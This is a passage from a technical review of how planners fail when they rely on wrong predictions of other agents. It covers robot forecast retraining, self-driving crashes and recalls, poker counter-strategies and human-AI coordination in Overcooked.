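| 20 with the highest regret | 3.76 | 0.016 | 0.333 m |
| All 76 | 1.18 | 0.013 | 0.326 m |

Training on the high-regret drives cut the collision cost by 65 per cent, about twice as much as training on the same number of random drives. The paper describes the high-regret drives as 23 per cent of the deployment data, although 20 of 76 is 26 per cent. It also calls the result competitive with training on everything, but the collision cost after training on the full set was less than a third of the cost after training on the high-regret drives. The random drives lowered regret just as much as the high-regret drives. The ranking is tentative because there were only three test drives.

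The original training penalised the prediction model for forecasting a collision with the robot's planned path, which pushes it towards predicting that people will give way. The retraining dropped this penalty. In a single training run on high-regret drives, restoring it raised the collision cost from 7.5 to 14.5, well above the value without any retraining. Many of these drives contained real collisions, so the penalty made it harder for the model to learn what had happened in them.

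### Checking the forecast during the drive

Regret becomes available only after the robot has acted. Confidence-aware prediction tries to catch a bad forecast while there is still time to change the plan. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from the model of imperfect human choice that Sadigh and colleagues used, and add a confidence factor β:

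P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the person)

A high β means that the person nearly always takes the action the model rates highest. With β = 0, all actions are equally likely, so the model has no predictive power. The robot updates its estimate of β by Bayes' rule as it watches the person. If the person behaves unexpectedly, this estimate falls, the forecast spreads over more possible movements, and the robot keeps a greater distance. The researchers demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a person.

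At the junction, suppose the model scores braking 1 point higher than holding speed for the oncoming driver. The predicted probability that he brakes is then 95 per cent if β = 3 and 50 per cent if β = 0. The car initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to β = 3. If he holds his speed at the first observation, this probability drops to 46 per cent, and if he does so again at the second, it drops to 7 per cent. The overall predicted probability that he will brake falls from 91 to 53 per cent over the two observations, so the car should wait.

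*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* classes methods of this kind as evaluating the prediction model in isolation, without checking whether its errors affect the robot's plan. This may matter little if the robot keeps a separate β for each person, because a wide forecast for someone far away rarely changes the best plan. But β, like the number c in BIBeR, can reflect only what the driver did before the car pulled out.

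## Crashes and recalls on public roads

In a simulator, researchers can see which predicted future a planner relied on, but the evidence from public roads comes mainly from accident reports and recall filings, most of them written by the companies that built the cars. A recall of self-driving cars is usually a software update. The company files a form describing the defect and the remedy with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In several of these forms, the company attributes a crash to a wrong prediction about another vehicle.

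### The Google car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus Google was testing in Mountain View, California, was about to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain ahead. The car moved left within its wide lane at 2 miles per hour to get around them, and its front corner hit the side of a bus passing at 15 miles per hour (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*). Neither the bus driver nor any of the 15 passengers was hurt. Google acknowledged that its car had predicted the bus would yield (CBS News, *DMV*). Its engineers then changed the software to treat buses as less likely to yield than other vehicles.

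The car's human test driver made the same mistake. According to Google's accident report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), the driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed it would stop or slow down. Since the driver made the same prediction, the car's error is unlikely to be a quirk that only a thorough search by the planner would find.

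Chris Urmson, who led the project, told Pritchard he believed the Lexus was moving before the bus started to pass. If so, the bus driver kept going after the car had begun to pull out, and the software was wrong about how the driver would respond to the car's move. That would be an intervention error if the software had learned from recordings in which drivers pulled out only when a bus was already slowing. The published accounts don't describe how the software made its forecast or give the probability it assigned to the bus yielding, and even a planner with accurate probabilities will sometimes crash when the unlikely response occurs.

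### Two Cruise crashes

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), from General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, describes a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. A driverless Cruise car had begun to turn left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 miles per hour in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the path of the Cruise car. An emergency component, the reflexive planner, braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. NBC San Diego reports minor injuries.

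The police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise still switched off unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars drove, until it released software with better predictions a month later. Cruise's original filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), says the company filed the recall because NHTSA suggested it.

A cautious action can depend on a prediction as much as a bold one does. In this case, the planner stopped the vehicle because it predicted that the other driver would cross the vehicle's path rather than give way, and he hit the vehicle where it had stopped.

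The second crash, on 23 March 2023, involved an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible hinge. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of a driverless Cruise car, and its rear section then hid the front section from the car's sensors. When the bus slowed down, the software wrongly treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would move with it, so the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

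Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, about ten weeks before the crash. It calls the cause a prediction error, but the software also misjudged what the hidden half of the bus was already doing. The error would have made every plan that kept up speed look safe, so a planner that compared only two plans, carrying on and braking, could have made the same choice as one that compared thousands.

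### Waymo and the towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both as contacts at low relative speed.

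According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software mispredicted the pickup's movement because the two vehicles kept facing different directions. Waymo doesn't say what movement the software predicted. It may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction it was pointing and so leave the lane.

Two cars made the same mistake within minutes, so the cause was probably a consistent fault rather than random error that happened to favour one plan. The situation was far from ordinary traffic, as in extremal Goodhart, but the tow truck created it rather than the planner's search.

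### Zoox and the car in the driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, was driving in Las Vegas when a passenger car edged towards its lane from the side. The robotaxi predicted that the car would continue forward, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped to let it pass, and the two collided (Carrier Management, 2025).

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle will enter the lane. The robotaxi may plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time when the vehicle stops. In this crash, the other driver yielded when the software expected him not to, the reverse of what happened in Mountain View. A contingent plan might have kept enough room for both responses, but Zoox doesn't say whether its planner could make one.

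Zoox found in simulation that the fault occurs only above 40 miles per hour. Two days after the crash, it therefore resumed driverless service in areas with lower speed limits, before it had finished the software update. The speed condition makes sense for any planner that corrects its mistakes by replanning, because a faster car has to commit earlier, using a forecast that reaches further ahead. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 2.6 seconds and 23 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour, but only 1.6 seconds and 9 metres from 25. Accumulated error could contribute to such a crash, but so could a forecast that was wrong from the first step.

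### The fatal Uber crash

The most detailed public record concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, obtained data on what the software had predicted. The table is based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, except for the last row, which comes from KPBS (2019).

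| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
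| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and could no longer use them to detect its motion. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted the object's path from that history and a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane, but Herzberg was walking across it. The software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk.

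A correct forecast 2.6 seconds before impact would have left the car enough room to stop. It was travelling at 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, so it was then about 52 metres from the point of impact. Steady braking of about 4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in that distance, well within the system's limit of 7. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 24 metres away and needed 29 metres to stop, even braking at the limit. By design, the system also suppressed emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the human operator to intervene. She did not do so in time, and police determined that she had been watching a television programme.

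In its final report, the NTSB explains that the software used the mapped route as its initial plan and changed it to avoid conflicts with detected objects. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no predicted path crossed the car's, so nothing prompted the software to change the route. The car would still have hit the pedestrian if an engineer had chosen that plan in advance. The misprediction therefore caused harm even though no search had favoured an overrated plan.

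The software made a new plan only in the last moments before the crash. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, the software planned to swerve around an object it had classified as a stationary obstacle, then abandoned the plan when it recognised the object as a moving bicycle.

### Harm, recalls and repairs

| Crash | Reported harm | Vehicles recalled | Software change |
|---|---|---|---|
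| Google, February 2016 | No injuries | None reported | Expects buses to yield less often |
| Uber, March 2018 | One death | None reported | Uses past positions when predicting paths; brakes to soften unavoidable crashes |
| Cruise, June 2022 | Minor injuries | 80 | Better predictions, after 33 days |
| Cruise, March 2023 | Not stated in the filing | 300 | Update for articulated vehicles, after 2 days |
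| Waymo, December 2023 | Minor damage, no injuries | 444 | Update for towed vehicles, installed after 9 to 32 days |
| Zoox, April 2025 | No injuries | 270 | Update for vehicles that edge out and stop, after 8 to 9 days |

A recall covers every vehicle that ran the affected software, so the number of vehicles recalled indicates the size of the fleet, not how often the fault occurred.

Other well-known crashes and recalls don't belong on this list. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. The technical investigation concluded that the car could not have predicted this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The recall of 950 vehicles that followed concerned what the software did after a collision, according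 to NHTSA.

The largest recalls of 2026 also involved faults unrelated to predicting what other road users would do. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might drive onto flooded roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It later recalled 3,871 that might enter closed motorway construction zones, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports.

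### Did the planner select the error?

All six records describe a wrong prediction. In some, the company also indicates that the prediction affected which plan the vehicle chose. Cruise determined that in the June 2022 collision, its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. This nearly tests whether the wrong prediction mattered, but the update changed more than the predictions. Zoox states that its vehicle may plan a path based on the wrong prediction.

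Any planner that scores plans against a forecast can choose badly when the forecast is wrong, even if it compares only two plans. Goodhart's law can explain a crash only if a stronger search made the bad choice more likely. Cruise describes its car's choice as one between "two different risk scenarios", and with only two options the optimiser's curse would be weak.

Suppose the Google car had compared 50 ways of pulling out. If the software had wrongly predicted that the bus would yield to all of them, even a weak search would have made the car pull out, and the fix would be to predict buses better. If a quirk in the model had caused that error for only one of them, a planner that considered 10 at random would have had a 20 per cent chance of considering the faulty plan, while a planner that considered all 50 would have been certain to.

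To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the candidate plans from the moment of the decision, the score of each, and the forecast behind each score. The investigator would then use a simulated bus driver to estimate what the rejected plans would have scored in practice, and compare the chosen plan's overestimate with the average overestimate. Rerunning the decision with fewer candidates would show whether the extra search had mattered.

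None of the public records for these six crashes contains the rejected plans with their scores. The recall forms have sections for the defect, the chronology and the remedy, but not for the planner's alternatives. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash comes closest. It lists the predicted paths, but not the plans that the software compared. The companies may well have the data. Pritchard reports that California requires Google to keep data from just before and after a collision. According to Koopman (2024), an 86-page technical analysis of Cruise's October 2023 crash is public only in redacted form.

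The repairs also don't show whether the planner's search had picked out the prediction errors behind these crashes. Google, Uber and Cruise all reported changes to how their software predicts movement, but better predictions would remove such errors whether or not a search had picked them out. The records are therefore good evidence that mispredictions cause crashes, but no evidence that searching harder caused these ones.

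### What a handful of crashes can't show

These cases are known because someone crashed and a company or an agency wrote about it. Mispredictions that did no harm are rarely made public, so the cases can't show how often forecasts fail or what share of failures leads to a collision. The companies also decide what to call a prediction error. Zoox had recalled 258 vehicles earlier in 2025 over unexpected braking that injured motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch*. Zoox reports that in one case its vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist in the next lane, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. A wrong forecast of the cyclist's path could have caused the hard braking, but so could other faults.

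Cruise reports one crash of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic, and is unusual in giving the number of turns. One crash is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If every turn carried the same small risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one crash in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. This estimate applies only to one type of crash with one company's software.

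Waymo's two contacts with the pickup compare with more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. They should not count as independent events, because both involved the same badly towed truck. When Waymo announced the recall, it also cited its own research, which found that its cars had significantly fewer police-reported and injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The announcement gives no figures, and the comparison covers crashes from all causes.

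Deaths are too rare to show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers after 10 million miles. By federal estimates, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving in 2024. At that rate, 10 million miles would bring 0.12 deaths on average, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would probably have none. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was lower.

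A planner with a low crash rate can still be subject to Goodhart's law. It can crash less often than human drivers, who get tired and distracted, and still drive worse than it would with a weaker search. To find out, a company would have to compare the same software at different search strengths. Crashes are so rare that doing this on public roads would take an enormous number of miles, and it would expose other people to the worse setting.

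## Poker and Overcooked: best responses to modelled players

Researchers can replay a computer game many times with the same player and different plans, which they can't do with a crash. This lets them measure how much worse a planner does when it trusts a wrong model of that player. They have done this in poker, where the other player is an opponent, and with a partner in the cooking game Overcooked. Both lines of work start from the best response, the policy that scores highest against a given model of the other players.

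Albrecht and Stone recount that programs for games such as chess traditionally assumed a perfect opponent. Researchers then recognised that real players have weaknesses, and that a program that exploits those weaknesses can win more than one that always assumes the worst. The extra winnings depend on the program's model of its opponent, and Albrecht and Stone warn that the model's predictions can be very unreliable if it omits something the player bases decisions on.

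### Fitting a model to poker hands

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, studied two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear during the hand. In each of four betting rounds, the players take turns to fold (give up the pot), call (match the other's bet) or raise by a fixed amount. They measure winnings in millibets, which are thousandths of the smaller bet. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. Luck affects the results so much that it takes over a million hands to detect an advantage of 10 millibets per hand with 95 per cent confidence.

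The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many for an exact best response. Johanson and colleagues therefore sorted hands of similar strength into groups, which left a simplified game of 6.45 billion states. They then built each response in four steps:

1. The opponent plays up to 5 million hands against a simple program that calls or raises at random.
2. For every situation in the simplified game, the researchers count how often the opponent folded, called and raised.
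3. These frequencies become the model's probabilities. Where the opponent never appeared, the model assumes a call.
4. An algorithm computes the strategy that wins the most against this model.

The random bets in the first step put the opponent in many different situations. When the opponent played against itself or a strong program instead, building a good model took considerably more hands.

### Trusting the model only part of the time

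A best response relies on the model completely. Johanson and colleagues propose a restricted Nash response, which assumes that in each hand the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible, without the player knowing which. The restricted Nash response is the player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. It is the ordinary best response when p = 1, but when p = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, which ignores the model and which no opponent can exploit.

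Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock 10 times, paper 5 times and scissors 5 times. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best response to a model with these frequencies is to play paper every round, which wins an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round against the model. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

If p is below 2/3, the opponent's free choices can fully offset the preference for rock. At p = 0.6, for example, the model accounts for rock in only 30 per cent of rounds, and the opponent can choose freely in the others so that all three moves are equally common overall. The safest reply is then to play all three equally often. Above 2/3, rock comes up in more than a third of rounds whatever the opponent freely chooses, so the response shifts towards paper. It still includes some rock, to protect against scissors, until p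 passes 8/9.

Now suppose that the 20 rounds were misleading, and the opponent really plays rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 15 and scissors 45:

| Trust p | Restricted Nash response | Return against the model | Return against the real player | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Each move equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.89 | Always paper | 0.25 | −0.05 | −1 |

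The predicted return rises at each step, while the real return rises and then falls, the pattern that Goodhart's law describes.

The strategy in the middle row is also a better compromise than switching at random between the other two. A player who plays "always paper" in a third of the rounds and the equal mixture in the rest has the same worst case of −0.33, but wins only 0.08 against the model.

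Johanson and colleagues prove that this holds in general: no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss wins more against the model. Let v be the value of the game, the return when both sides play an equilibrium. Let u be the response's return against the model and ε its worst-case loss relative to v. The opponent's free part does as much damage as possible, so the response earns

p·u + (1−p)(v − ε)

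in the modified game. A rival strategy that earns u′ against the model and can lose no more than ε earns at least p·u′ + (1−p)(v − ε) against the same opponent. Since the response is the best reply to that opponent, u′ cannot be larger than u. The proof says nothing about the return against the real player, whom the model may misrepresent.

In poker, the researchers plotted winnings against the modelled player and worst-case loss for different values of p. As p approaches 1, the worst-case loss reaches thousands of millibets per hand, much worse than folding every hand. But winnings rise steeply and then level off as the worst-case loss grows, so giving up a small part of the winnings removes most of the risk.

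### What the strategies won

Johanson and colleagues modelled seven poker programs. PsOpti4, PsOpti6 and three programs whose names begin with S are designed to play an equilibrium strategy, while A60 and A80 are failed experiments with large weaknesses. For the restricted responses, the researchers set p separately for each opponent so that the worst-case loss was close to 100 millibets per hand. An eighth program, CFR5, plays an approximate equilibrium strategy without modelling its opponent.

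The table gives winnings in millibets per hand. "Others" means the average against CFR5 and the six programs that the strategy was not designed to beat.

| Modelled program | Best response: modelled program | Best response: others | Restricted response: modelled program | Restricted response: others | CFR5: modelled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
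| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

Every best response beat the program it was designed for but lost on average to the other programs. Even A60, a weak player that loses 93 millibets per hand to CFR5, beat all six best responses designed for other programs.

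Small differences between opponents mattered too. S1239 and S1399 come from the same algorithm and differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30 per cent less than the 106 that S1239's own best response won. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for S1239's own restricted response.

The restricted response to S1239 also won slightly more from S1239 than the best response did. This could not happen against the model in the simplified game, where no strategy can win more than the best response. Some of the best response's gain against the model must therefore have come from errors in the model or the simplification. The gap is only 5 millibets, but the researchers put the uncertainty of these matches at 2 millibets.

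Against the same groups of "others", the restricted response still won less in every row than CFR5, which averaged between 46 and 62. When the average included the modelled program, four of the seven restricted responses won more than CFR5. A restricted response is therefore better than CFR5 only if the modelled program is likely enough to be the opponent.

In a real match, a program can try several strategies and keep those that work. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four best responses to choose from and another four restricted responses, and let each adjust its choice over 1,000 hands. Both then played two competition programs they had no model of. The program with restricted responses won more from them than the equilibrium strategy did, while the one with best responses did poorly.

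### Trust that depends on the amount of data

*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed that restricted Nash responses can overfit to errors in the opponent model. Johanson and Bowling used a million games to model a slightly too aggressive program based on an earlier one called Orange. As p rose, the responses won more against the model, but at high p they did markedly worse against the program itself. With models built from fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the responses win less and left them easier to exploit.

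This experiment isolates selected error unusually well. The model, the opponent's fixed strategy and the length of the game all stay the same as p changes, so neither accumulated error nor the opponent's reactions can explain the drop. A higher p lets the algorithm tailor its strategy more closely to the model, including the parts that are wrong. But the opponent is a computer program, and people may be harder or easier to model.

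The parameter p has a further weakness, since it expresses the same trust in every part of the model. A poker model may rest on thousands of observations of the first bet and on one or two of a rare sequence late in the hand. Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response therefore sets the trust separately for each situation. One of their formulas is

trust = P_max × n/(n + s)

where n is the number of times the opponent acted in that situation, P_max is an upper limit and s is a constant. In situations that the data never reached, trust is zero and the player prepares for the worst.

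Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so the formula sets p. With P_max = 1 and s = 1, four observed rounds give a trust of 0.80. If those rounds contained two rocks, one paper and one scissors, the responding player would mix rock and paper. After 20 rounds in the same proportions, trust is 0.95 and the responding player always chooses paper, which loses to the real player in the example. With s = 5, the 20 rounds give a trust of 0.80 and the responding player keeps the safer mixture. Someone using data-biased responses must therefore still decide how quickly trust should grow.

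Johanson and Bowling compared four ways of setting trust. Making no predictions for unseen situations did not prevent the overfitting, so the observed frequencies must also have contributed to it. Requiring at least ten observations did prevent it, even with P_max = 1, and so did two rules that raised trust gradually. With only 100 or 1,000 games of data, strategies built with the gradual rule they tested won barely more than an equilibrium strategy, but they also carried very little extra risk when P_max was below 1.

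The new method could also learn from games the opponent had played against itself. Such games never reach many of the situations that a different player would create, so restricted Nash responses could not learn from them.

### Opponents that keep learning

A poker program with a fixed strategy can't exploit a player who has adapted to it. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) tested what happens when an opponent can exploit that adaptation. Two agents controlled different parts of one simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant". One was rewarded for moving the robot forwards and the other for moving it backwards.

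The forward-moving agent first trains against a group of five opponents, then records 10 episodes of an unfamiliar opponent's behaviour. An agent that trains only against a copy of that opponent may become vulnerable to others. Shen and How therefore regularise the opponent model, adding terms that keep it from following the data too closely. The model is trained to imitate the recorded behaviour, stay similar to the original group, and beat the agent.

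The safety test adds a second opponent that keeps learning to exploit the agent while the agent adapts to the first. In the scores below, an agent that trains directly against the newcomer gets 1 for adaptation, and one that trains only against the group gets 0. For robustness, these two scores are reversed.

| Terms in the opponent model | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
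|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate, learn to win | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Imitate, stay near the group | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Without the group term, the agent adapted best but was by far the easiest to exploit. The term that lets the model learn to win helped a great deal with the ant but didn't help with the swimmer. Shen and How chose the weights of the terms using the results against both test opponents, so an agent that had to set them in advance would probably do worse.

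### Cooking with a partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study partners instead of opponents. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The researchers used five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must agree on a direction around a counter. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so neither can make and serve a soup alone.

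The standard way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. The agent doesn't explicitly predict its partner's actions, but it learns actions that work if the partner behaves as it would. Carroll and colleagues also trained agents in populations of three and wrote a planner that chooses both players' moves, like the joint planner at the junction, and replans after every step.

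For the alternative, the researchers recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and split the recordings in half. They trained a model on one half to imitate the human players, a method called behaviour cloning. A new agent then learned to play with this model by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a second cloned model on the other half and used it as the simulated human in the tests.

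### Why a shared goal doesn't help

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to argue that mispredictions matter more between partners than between opponents, even though partners want the same result. In the competitive game, the AI chooses a branch where it expects 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if the human plays along, but the human makes the other move and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

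The difference lies in what the predicted return stands for. Let R(a, b) be the AI's return when it plays a and the human plays b. Against an opponent, a careful AI expects

max over a of (min over b of R(a, b))

which is a floor. If the human deviates from the predicted move, the AI gets at least as much. With a partner whom it assumes to be perfect, it expects

max over a and b of R(a, b)

which is a ceiling, so a deviation can only leave the return unchanged or lower it. This would explain why self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go, although those programs never practised with people.

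### Results with simulated and real people

In Overcooked, self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the simulated human. They struggled to match even the cloned model, which only imitates people. The agent trained with a cloned human did better, though not as well as one trained with the same model used in the test.

The planner that chose both cooks' moves followed the same pattern in the two kitchens where the researchers could run it. They noticed that its plans relied on the partner moving as efficiently as possible, but the simulated human was much slower, and replanning at every step didn't make up for the difference. A second planner used a cloned model to predict its partner and did well only when that model was exactly right. With the model from the other half of the data, it often got stuck in a loop until the end of the game. Both players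 always took their most probable action in these tests, which made such loops more likely.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three of the kitchens, the agent trained with a cloned human scored higher than both the self-play and population agents. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

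The result also depended partly on which games the researchers counted. They left out 41, many because the participant mostly watched the AI or got in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over population training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while the human filled the other. The agent trained with a behaviour-cloned model of a human could use either pot and often followed the human's choice of route.

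These results show that planners do worse when they mispredict other players, but they do not directly test Goodhart's law. Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents became more specialised as training went on, but did not measure how less-trained versions scored with people. They also warned that reinforcement learning will exploit a cloned model in situations unlike its training data. Training with that model helped less in the two kitchens where it imitated people poorly.

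### Unfamiliar partners and kitchens

Later researchers mostly replaced the single human model with a varied population of practice partners. In fictitious co-play, for example, researchers train several self-play agents from different random starting points and keep versions from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all of them.

Such a population can still leave out something that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes where the human prefers to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its practice partners had tried to earn the highest reward, so none had shown such a preference.

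Training an agent with deliberately different partners can help. In a study with 25 people in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), only one of four agents, CoMeDi, scored higher than people did with an expert human partner. CoMeDi had trained with partners chosen for their incompatible habits.

Recent work also varies the kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding that self-play across many generated kitchens produces agents that cooperate better with people. Carroll and colleagues suggested this possibility in 2019, since an agent that has to work in many kitchens may need more general habits. But varied surroundings were not enough in a simple task where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained this way coped with new goal positions but did worse with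 new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as the agent Zhang and colleagues propose.

That agent trains in two stages, both across many kitchens. Six self-play agents learn first, and a new agent then practises with early, middle and late versions of them. While the new agent learns to act, it also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. Without this prediction task, its scores with unfamiliar agents fell.

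In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent had the highest average score of six methods, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other methods had trained specifically for them. Its practice partners were less varied than CoMeDi's, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.43 on a measure of how much their choices of action differed, so greater diversity by that measure doesn't guarantee better cooperation.

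The agent's internal state reflected its partner's skill, and the agent adjusted its actions accordingly. With a weak partner, for instance, it tended to finish filling one pot itself. Zhang and colleagues found less evidence that it tracked what a particular partner intended to do next.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good results from training with varied and imperfect partners. In its study, 40 people played one-minute games, and its agent scored higher and collided with people less often per delivery.

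The five standard kitchens make these tests easier than they look. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that they all contain only onions and a single recipe, so an agent has to predict where its partner will go but not what the partner wants to cook. Games are also short, which leaves little time to learn about a new partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 steps, compared with 400 or 600 in many earlier studies, to compare how well agents adapt during a game.

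### Opponents and partners

A wrong model of an opponent can do more harm once the opponent notices. The player who always chooses paper loses only 0.05 per round to someone who hasn't noticed, but 1 per round to someone who has. A partner who notices a misprediction, however, has a reason to make up for it. In one kitchen, self-play agents kept trying to carry soup through a square where the human might be standing, and people learned to keep out of the way. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why self-play agents did relatively better with real people than with the simulated human, which couldn't learn.

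The remedies also differ. A restricted Nash response protects a poker player by preparing for the opponent who does the most damage. Worst-case planning can make a car wait too long in traffic, and it may offer no guidance in a cooperative game. In Forced Coordination, the score is zero whatever the agent does if its partner does nothing. Suppose the partner follows the model with probability p and otherwise does nothing for the whole game. The agent's average return is then p times its return with the model, so the same strategy is best for every p above zero, and lowering p doesn't make the agent any less dependent on the model. Practising with many partners avoids this problem because it prepares the agent for people who cook differently, rather than for a partner who does nothing.
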